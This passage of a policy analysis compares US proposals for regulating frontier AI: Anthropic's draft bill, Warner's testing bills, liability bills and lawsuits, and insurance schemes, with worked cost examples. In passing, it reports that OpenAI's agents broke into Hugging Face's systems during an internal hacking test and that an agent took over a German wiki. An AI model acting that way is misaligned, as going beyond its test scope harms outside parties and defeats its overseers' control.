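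Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. The company could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Companies would also have to write safety frameworks, publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

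To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

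The table compares the three plans that would set out a procedure for testing or blocking a model. Warner's column combines his two bills.

| | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Warner's bills | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Press reports of an unpublished draft | Legislative text | Legislative text, not introduced |
| Who tests | In dispute | NSA, with infrastructure operators (July) | Outside evaluators, whom the company may pay |
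| Time before release | Not public | 21 days (July); 45 days (September) | Periodic assessments |
| Reports | Not public | Time limits of 30 days and 72 hours (September) | Imminent risks within 72 hours of an assessment; critical safety incidents |
| Who can block a model | The government, to an extent still in dispute | Nobody; fines for release without NSA access (July) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
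| Evidence needed | That the model is unsafe | For a fine, that the NSA did not get access in time (July) | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The company's defense | A challenge in federal court | Seven days to withdraw the model and give access (July) | Argument before the judge |

### A disputed biological weapons test

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March. An outside team asks volunteers with no laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Those using the model get 12 of 20 steps right, while those using only a search engine get 8. The team reasonably considers this a serious warning. The developer replies, also reasonably, that nobody solved the hardest steps and that its filters would refuse most of the questions.

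Warner's September bill would give officials the model by 15 January. They could repeat the experiment with the filters switched off and ask biodefense experts whether the extra four steps matter. By mid-February they might conclude that the outside team was right. If the bill left the final decision to the developer, as the July text does, the developer could still release the model on 1 March. Officials would have two weeks to persuade it not to or to find another power, such as export controls.

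Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome would depend first on the evaluator. If it finished on 10 February and judged the danger serious but not imminent, the 72-hour duty would not apply, and the Commerce Department might learn little before the release. If it judged the danger imminent, the department would hear by 13 February, and its lawyers would have 16 days to prepare a case and win an order before the release.

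The judge would face the same disagreement between experts. Suppose the department's witnesses estimate a 5 percent chance that the model will help someone kill 10,000 people within a year. The expected number of deaths is 500, ten times the draft's threshold. But a judge who took "imminent" to mean both soon and likely would refuse the order, and the developer could release the model. If the judge granted the order, the developer would have to obey it, whereas under Warner's July bill it could ignore the NSA's guidance.

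Warner's approach would therefore give the government better evidence earlier, and Anthropic's would give it an enforceable order if it could prove an imminent danger. The model in the disputed case would probably come out on time under either approach. The FRONTIER Act could change that, because a Commerce Secretary who judged the risk imminent could suspend the model before launch and defend the decision afterward.

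### Whether to block first or argue first

Much of the dispute over Anthropic's draft is about this order. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs, said the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later.

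Existing safety law contains both approaches. When a federal inspector finds an imminent danger at a factory, the Labor Department has to ask a court to stop the work. The court can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, but for no more than five days. A federal mine inspector can order miners out of a dangerous area immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterward. A mining disaster can kill many people before a court acts, and so could a model that helps make a weapon.

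The case for blocking a model before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a court order can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, so an order issued after release would still prevent later misuse. It would not help if someone had already used the model to plan an attack or stolen its weights.

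A wrongful block would also do damage. June's export controls cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide. Mowshowitz favors blocking first, but he thinks the controls permanently harmed the reputation of American technology. A short hold that expired unless a judge extended it would protect companies against a long arbitrary shutdown and give the government time to prepare its evidence. Anthropic's draft would rely entirely on the department and the court to act quickly.

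### The safety groups' objections

Safety advocates criticized the draft within days. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft would require a judge to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Judges normally weigh both harms before issuing an injunction, but developers' lawyers could argue that Congress had left out the second on purpose.

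Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The draft would bar every federal department or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. It would also bar state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Cimino answered that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. Both may be right, since an export control limits who can receive a model and does not formally suspend it. Anthropic still had to shut its models down for everyone in June, so a judge might have to decide whether such a control counts as a suspension. The FRONTIER Act similarly bars other officials from suspending models, but it also gives the Secretary emergency powers.

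The critics also objected to the evaluators. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft does not require evaluators to be licensed or meet a minimum standard, so they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had listed "evaluator licensing" among the jobs Congress might take on, so the draft was weaker than the framework allowed for.

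The evaluators would matter even more because the government might have no other source of information from inside the company. If a careless evaluator missed a danger, the Commerce Department would have no evidence to show a judge. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private evaluators need government approval and that officials must keep the authority to act when evaluators fail.

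Cimino defended the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft by saying it came from California law. But California uses the threshold mainly to decide which risks a developer must plan for and report, so the public loses some information if it is set high. Under Anthropic's draft, the same threshold determines whether the government may stop a model. The government therefore could not act to prevent a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack likely to cause $600 million in damage. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

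Hashim did say the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research. He attributed its weaknesses to Anthropic protecting itself after the government targeted it. Cimino's explanation was more political. He said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law.

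### The promised rewrite

Cimino said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not child safety or civil rights laws. Victims could still sue under state common law.

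The June framework was more cautious about overriding state law. It would have Congress override state rules only in return for a strong federal law, resolve unclear cases in the states' favor, and give companies no safe harbor for complying with the federal rules. Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down a model.

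The rewrite Cimino described could repair part of the draft. If California could require evaluators to have biological expertise and no financial ties to the company, Anthropic and OpenAI would need better evaluators than the federal text requires. Companies would lose some of the uniformity that preemption is supposed to provide. The rewrite would not by itself lower the burden of proof in court or let the Commerce Department set standards as AI changes. Under the leaked draft, only Congress could strengthen the main rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

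### After the November elections

Cruz and Klobuchar had another chance in the lame duck session, but they do not seem to have announced an agreement or held a markup by early December. There was also no public sign that they had tried to attach a bill to the annual defense authorization. Anthropic's draft had no announced sponsor, and Warner's bills will lapse on 3 January unless they pass first.

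Because of the Democratic victory, Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule in 2027 and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair. Cantwell is next in line for the chair, so the committee could start from the demand for government testers that complicated the talks. But a bill based on that demand would still need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans, and the signature of a president who prefers voluntary reviews.

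## Bills and lawsuits that make developers pay for harm

Liability law lets developers decide whether to release a model but makes them pay if it hurts someone. Unlike a power to block dangerous models, it doesn't depend on officials recognizing the danger in time. Several members of Congress want to make developers liable under federal law. The most detailed bill is the AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri).

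The Trump administration also favors liability but sees no need for a new statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if "creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the business using the model should pay.

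### The four claims in the AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, as the law already treats cars and medicines. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it covers almost any software that uses algorithms to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the maker of a spam filter would face the same rules as OpenAI. The bill defines harm to include injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to a person's reputation and serious emotional distress.

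Suppose a retired teacher uses an AI agent to pay her bills, and it sends $40,000 to a fraudster who forged an invoice. She could sue the developer on any of four grounds:

- Defective design: the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the agent. She would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, such as asking her to confirm any payment to a new account.
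- Failure to warn: the developer knew, or should have foreseen, that forged invoices could fool the agent but did not warn her adequately.
- Breach of warranty: the developer promised that the agent would never pay a new account without approval, and it did.
- Unreasonably dangerous product: the agent was already defective when the developer sold or distributed it. This is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken "all possible care".

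For each claim, the plaintiff would have to show that the failure probably caused her loss. The bill makes this easier by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause. This helps with AI because even the developer may be unable to identify the faulty part of a model. She also would not need to propose an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define that phrase (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

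The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that nobody programmed the agent to act as it did. But the same definition refers to "intended or known" characteristics, so a developer could argue that a behavior nobody had discovered before the accident was not part of the design.

### Who could sue, and the developer's defenses

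Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue in federal court. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would start when they turn 18.

Companies are missing from that list, even though the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer". Hugging Face would probably have to sue OpenAI under other laws or persuade an attorney general to bring the case. The strict liability claim would also fit poorly, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, not through a product that OpenAI had sold or distributed. The sponsors wrote the bill mainly with chatbots in mind, and its findings mention teenagers who died after using them.

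A developer would not have to warn about a risk that is obvious to an ordinary user, though the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a child. It would not be strictly liable for harm that came solely from a major change someone else made without its approval and that it could not reasonably have anticipated. Complying with safety regulations would count in the developer's favor but would not guarantee protection from liability. Breaking a regulation would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risk that regulation addresses, so a binding federal safety standard would make some suits much easier to win.

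A clause in a developer's terms of service would be unenforceable if it stopped customers from bringing these claims in court or unreasonably limited what they could recover.

The bill would treat a business that uses an AI system (a "deployer") as liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. The deployer would also be liable for the developer's failures if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. For example, a hospital that licensed a diagnostic tool from a startup that later went bankrupt could owe everything the startup would have owed. This would give victims a second source of compensation and deployers a reason to check their suppliers' finances, but it could be hard on small businesses that cannot test a model themselves.

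The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could add stronger protections. The sponsors say they want predictable rules for companies, but a federal floor gives companies less uniformity than the preemption in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also apply to suits filed after enactment over earlier harm, which raises due process concerns, according to the National Law Review.

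PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows that the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee by June 2026. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when Durbin retires from the Senate, so Hawley will need another Democratic partner to revive it in the same form. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar product liability claims in a broader draft AI bill in March, according to PYMNTS.

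### A safe harbor in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

In return, the developer would have to publish design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model and its performance. PYMNTS says these disclosures are meant for the professionals who rely on the product. The bill text on congress.wiki would also require the developer to describe the product's known limitations and failure modes, and to keep its documents up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or caused harm on purpose would lose the protection. The bill would override state liability rules on the same subject.

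If an AI tool misses a tumor on a scan and the radiologist relies on it, the patient could sue the developer under the AI LEAD Act. The RISE Act would let the patient sue only the radiologist or the hospital, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions. That approach makes sense if the professional can catch the error. Radiologists are trained to check scans, and they already carry malpractice insurance. But a radiologist can't tell from a model card reporting a 2 percent error rate which of 50 scans is wrong. The developer is better placed to lower that rate, and the RISE Act would remove one of its reasons to do so.

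The RISE Act would not affect most suits by people who use chatbots at home, or a suit by a company like Hugging Face, because those cases don't involve a professional serving a client.

### Liability for agents that hack

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the law does not treat an agent as a person capable of criminal intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could go to prison for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports. This is true only in some cases, because a victim may still be able to sue a careless developer for negligence under state law.

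On 29 September 2026, Hawley announced a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He compared agents to other products and argued that an agent's makers should be responsible if it crashed a hospital's emergency room. Within days, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill covering criminal and civil liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

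Their AI Agent Accountability Act, described in a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, would amend the hacking law. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

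The legal standard for developers is stricter than Hawley's announcement implied. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" describe negligence. OpenAI clearly knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability when they attacked Hugging Face, so a trial would depend on whether it had isolated the test reasonably well. Prison would be a severe penalty for an engineering mistake, and it could discourage companies from running hacking tests, whose results regulators need.

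Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, went further on 7 October with a discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier to sue for third parties, such as Hugging Face, that never agreed to a contract with the developer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged Congress to adopt strict liability at Hawley's hearing a week earlier.

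| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Durbin and Hawley | Lummis | Hawley and Murphy | Trahan |
| Harm | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm from AI products | Errors in a professional's work for a client | Hacking by AI agents | Harm by AI agents |
| When the developer is liable | Careless design or warning, broken promise, or unreasonably dangerous defect | Existing law applies if it was reckless or did not meet the disclosure conditions | It should have known the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Even if it took reasonable care |

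Trahan's draft would spare courts from deciding which safeguards were reasonable. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to find precautions that no court would have known to require. But it would make developers pay for some harm they could not reasonably have prevented, and a model's behavior also depends on the customer's instructions. If a customer told an agent to get a rival's price list "by any means", a rule that held only the developer liable would give the customer little reason to be careful.

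### Suits over deaths linked to chatbots

Families have already used state law to sue AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court ruled the chatbot app could be a product because the plaintiff's claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A broad free-speech defense could have ended many such suits before the families saw any internal documents.

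Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The settlements avoided a trial, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The Florida ruling may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

OpenAI faces similar claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it in San Francisco in August 2025 over ChatGPT's conversations with him before his suicide, and seven more suits followed in November. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, arguing that he had broken its rules of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. The AI LEAD Act would weaken the argument about rule-breaking, because its strict liability claim covers products that are dangerous when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

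The suits may have helped make chatbots safer. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued, though lawmakers and regulators were also pressing the company. These cases are relatively well suited to the courts because saved conversations show what the chatbot wrote, each case concerns one victim, and large companies can afford the damages.

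### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

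California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private group that wins a suit under it can get an order to stop the practice, and customers can get back money the company took from them. The law does not allow damages, so the suit would not compensate anyone for an injury. But it could let a court act before a catastrophe, whereas an ordinary claim for damages has to wait for the harm.

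To sue under this law, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, but not if it did so only to prepare the lawsuit. Public Citizen could cite its work on AI risks, but the companies will probably reply that it would have done that work anyway.

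Proving that frontier development is unfair will be harder. A chief executive's warning is good evidence that the company took a danger seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is or that the company's conduct is illegal. Courts often weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, and here the judge would compare a disputed future disaster with products that people use every day. California courts can also decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complicated economic policy. The companies can argue that California already made its choice in SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not ban development.

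The judge could reject a halt but order something narrower, such as better isolation during hacking tests. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, uses the same law in a more conventional way, because it concerns an attack that had already happened. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the Public Citizen case had barely begun by early December.

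### Why liability may fail for catastrophes

Victims normally have to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous virus with textbooks and a search engine, and an AI model raises that to 3 percent. If the attacker succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three, so the victims would lose even though the developer had increased the risk by half. The evidence would be even weaker for an open-weight model, because the attacker could run it on a private computer and leave the developer no record of its output.

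The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make some AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would apply if a model trained with more than 10^26 operations caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

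Courts also work slowly. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008. The prospect of a judgment decades later can still make a company careful, but less so if its managers expect to have left by then. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working courts to hear the claims.

Even a perfect court could not collect more than the company owns. If the developer always lost in court and had no insurance, then

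expected payment = probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

If a company with $1 trillion in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $10 billion because it can't pay more than its assets. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion and the company's expected payment by $5 billion. If the precaution cost $8 billion, a company that looked only at its own expected costs would not take it.

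A company may be able to pay far less than its market value. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion in late November mainly because investors expected large future profits. A disaster could destroy those expectations before any victim was paid, and shareholders are not normally liable for the company's debts. Small developers could pay even less. A startup with $2 billion in assets would have an expected payment of $20 million for the same risk, so liability would deter it far less than Anthropic.

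Japan faced this problem after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The plant's owner, Tepco, had strict and unlimited liability, and the law required it to carry 120 billion yen of insurance or similar cover. Official estimates of the cost have since passed 20 trillion yen. The government had to finance the compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

Liability works much better for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could not stop a model over a cyberattack likely to do $600 million in damage, because that amount is below the bill's threshold. But Anthropic could easily pay it, so the company would have good reason to prevent the attack if victims could prove their case.

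### Compulsory insurance

Congress could require developers to carry insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. Developers would then pay for the risk through premiums, before any harm occurred. An insurer that estimated a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion claim would charge at least $1 billion a year. If better containment halved that chance, the developer could save about $500 million a year. Weil's 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposed that the required coverage should increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

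Insurers can also act as private inspectors. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to examine their customers' boilers, because preventing an explosion was cheaper than paying for one. An AI insurer might refuse to cover a hacking test on a network connected to the internet.

Any premium for catastrophic AI harm would be largely a guess, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, whereas boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. Insurers are already wary, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The industry also lacks the money for the worst cases. The broker Aon estimates that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. That capital also has to cover hurricanes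 and earthquakes. A requirement for $5 trillion of coverage would amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody could sell the policy.

Insurance also depends on a liability rule. If victims cannot prove negligence or causation, the insurer owes nothing and has little reason to inspect the firms it covers. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) called for more research on combining approaches to liability for AI agents.

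### A pooled fund like the nuclear industry's

Since the 1970s, the Price-Anderson Act has made the owners of American nuclear reactors share the cost of any major accident. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together can cover about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

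Cristian Trout, a researcher who studies AI insurance, drew on this precedent in 2024 to argue for strict but limited liability for frontier developers, with mandatory insurance. A shared fund would also give the companies a reason to watch each other, and they understand each other's technology better than most government inspectors do. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants, partly because one operator's mistake could hurt all the others.

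However, a pool of AI developers would be small. If six companies each promised up to $50 billion, they would have $300 billion, or 6 percent of the $5 trillion harm in the example. A cap on liability also weakens the companies' incentive to prevent harm above the cap, which is why critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy. Unless contributions depended on risk, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one. Mutual inspection could also let rivals see each other's research or give them an excuse to coordinate on prices and release dates.

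### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most unusual proposal is for courts to award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an incident did little damage but could easily have become a catastrophe. This would make the company pay for that risk while it still had the money.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with $1 trillion in assets would expect to pay only $100 million, because courts could not collect more than it owns. If the same release has a 9 percent chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion for the near miss would add the missing $900 million to the developer's expected payment. A large developer could survive paying $10 billion but would have a strong reason to avoid the risk.

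Such an award might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy due process. If the near miss did $1 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 10,000 times the compensation. In 1993 the Court allowed a ratio far above ten, partly because of the harm the defendant's plan could have caused. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, and few of a catastrophe's potential victims would be. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would remove. Congress could avoid some of these problems by creating a civil penalty paid to the government, though the Constitution would limit that too.

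The penalty would also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Courts could use the Hugging Face attack to judge how well OpenAI isolates its tests, but experts would disagree widely about how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe. An estimate ten times too high would make the penalty roughly ten times too high. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

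Large penalties for near misses, of $10 billion for example, would also give companies more reason to hide incidents or to stop looking for evidence of them. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agent's takeover of a German wiki even though it faced no such penalty. Congress could require companies to report incidents and lower the penalties for those that report early, but investigators would still need a way to find unreported incidents.

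## How each instrument changes a firm's decisions

Stakes, taxes, audits and lawsuits are easier to compare when each applies to the same firm facing the same choice. The firm used here is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

The firm has $800 billion in assets, the most that victims could collect from it. It is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. A better containment system would cost $5 billion and cut that chance to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the benefit to society would be twice the cost.

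To begin with, suppose the managers know these probabilities and care only about money. They have no rivals or reputation to worry about, and they expect the victims of a disaster to sue and win.

### Strict liability, negligence and insurance

Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay $8 billion without the containment system (1 percent of $800 billion) and $4 billion with it. The system would save the firm $4 billion but cost $5 billion, so the firm would decline it. The firm would adopt the system only if victims could collect more than $1 trillion, because half a percent of $1 trillion is $5 billion. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed how limited assets weaken incentives in this way in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

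Under negligence, a firm that installs the containment system owes nothing after a disaster if courts regard the system as reasonable care. Installing it would save the whole $8 billion, so the firm would do so. Shavell found that, for this reason, limited assets weaken negligence less than strict liability. In the example, negligence would lead any firm with more than $500 billion in assets to install the system, while strict liability requires twice that amount.

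For a disaster that would cost more than the firm can pay, a negligence rule could prevent more harm than strict liability, even though strict liability usually looks tougher. This is a reason to prefer the Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents, which makes liability depend on reasonable safeguards, to Trahan's strict liability draft. Negligence loses this advantage if courts cannot tell which safeguards were reasonable or whether the firm used them.

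Negligence does less to stop a firm from releasing a model that is too dangerous even with good precautions. Suppose the model would earn the firm $12 billion and benefit nobody else. The containment system would cost $5 billion and leave $10 billion of expected harm, for a total cost to society of $15 billion. The firm would still release the model, because it would pay for the system, owe nothing for the harm and keep $7 billion. A safety standard has the same weakness if it only specifies which precautions firms must take.

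Compulsory insurance could make the firm take the full $2 trillion loss into account. A fair premium would be $20 billion without the system and $10 billion with it, so the firm would install it. The firm would not buy this much insurance voluntarily, since three-fifths of the premium would cover losses it could not pay itself. Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has installed the system. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, a fully insured firm would save nothing by installing the system and would have even less reason to do so than an uninsured one. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) found that such insurance improves care if insurers can observe it and otherwise weakens it.

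Private insurers could not provide enough cover in any case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. Adding that to the firm's own assets would raise its saving from $4 billion to only $4.1 billion. To change its decision, the firm would need more than $200 billion of cover, nearly a fifth of the $1.1 trillion in spare capital that American property and casualty insurers hold against all their risks.

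Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, has also argued that the government could insure disasters that private insurers can't, and charge premiums based on the risk. The invented firm could easily pay a $20 billion premium, even though it could never pay $2 trillion after a disaster. The premium would in effect tax risk, whereas under the taxes now before Congress a firm would owe the same on its tokens, revenue or electricity whether or not it had contained its models properly.

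### Passive stakes and profit taxes

If a public fund owned half of the firm but had no vote, and strict liability still applied, the private owners would bear $2.5 billion of the cost and receive $2 billion of the saving. Managers who want to raise the share price would still decline the precaution, because halving both the cost and the saving leaves the cost larger.

A profit tax has the same effect if it treats costs and losses alike. Desai, Dyck and Zingales call the state "de facto the largest minority shareholder" in almost all corporations because of its tax claim. The 21 percent corporate tax would reduce the cost of the precaution to $3.95 billion and the saving to $3.16 billion. *Taxation of Corporate Capital Income* similarly argues that the government absorbs part of both the expected return on an investment and its uncertainty, which leaves firms' incentives to invest basically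 unaffected.

Actual taxes are less symmetrical. In *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, Domar and Musgrave (1944) analyzed taxes with and without a deduction for losses separately. A firm bankrupted by a disaster has no later profits from which to deduct the loss. If the invented firm could deduct the precaution but not the disaster, it would compare a cost of $3.95 billion with a saving of $4 billion and install the system for a net gain of $50 million. This incentive would be an accident of the tax code, and it would not arise at a firm that has no taxable profit yet. Under a revenue tax, the firm would still compare a cost of $5 billion with a saving of $4 billion.

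### Votes, standards and the power to block

People's Policy Project (2026) separates two of Sanders's reasons for public ownership: the public could steer companies through its votes and share their gains through dividends. Only the votes can change this decision.

Public representatives could count the $1.2 trillion of harm that the firm could not pay for. The containment system would lower that part of the expected harm by $6 billion. The public would also get a $2 billion share of the firm's saving, for a total gain of $8 billion at a cost of $2.5 billion, so its representatives should vote for the system. The private owners would still lose $500 million and might vote against it. If the decision reached the board, the public representatives could use their half of the votes to block the release until the managers installed the system.

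If the fund's managers cared only about the value of its shares, they would vote against the system, as the private owners would. The managers therefore need a mandate to consider people outside the company when they vote. The Sanders bill contains one, while the 5 percent stake that OpenAI discussed reportedly came with no special powers.

A binding standard could require the containment system. Under strict liability, the firm would gain $1 billion by breaking the rule, so the expected penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change its decision. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would take 1,000 days to reach $1 billion, while its penalty of $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order would take 100 days.

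Without liability, the firm would gain the full $5 billion by breaking the rule. Strict liability alone is too weak to make this firm take the precaution, but it cuts the fine needed to enforce the rule by four-fifths. If officials caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion with liability and $10 billion without it.

A power to block the release could work faster. If the model would earn $100 million a day, a ten-day delay would cost the firm as much as it gained by skipping the precaution. Officials would still need to know that the firm had skipped it and have the legal authority to act.

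The test that officials or auditors apply matters just as much. If the hypothetical model had $100 billion of expected benefits, it could pass the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test with $20 billion of expected harm, even though a $5 billion system would remove half of that harm. A better test would be whether the next precaution is worth its cost. The bill's under secretary might be able to include such a test in the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

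### What disclosure and audits add

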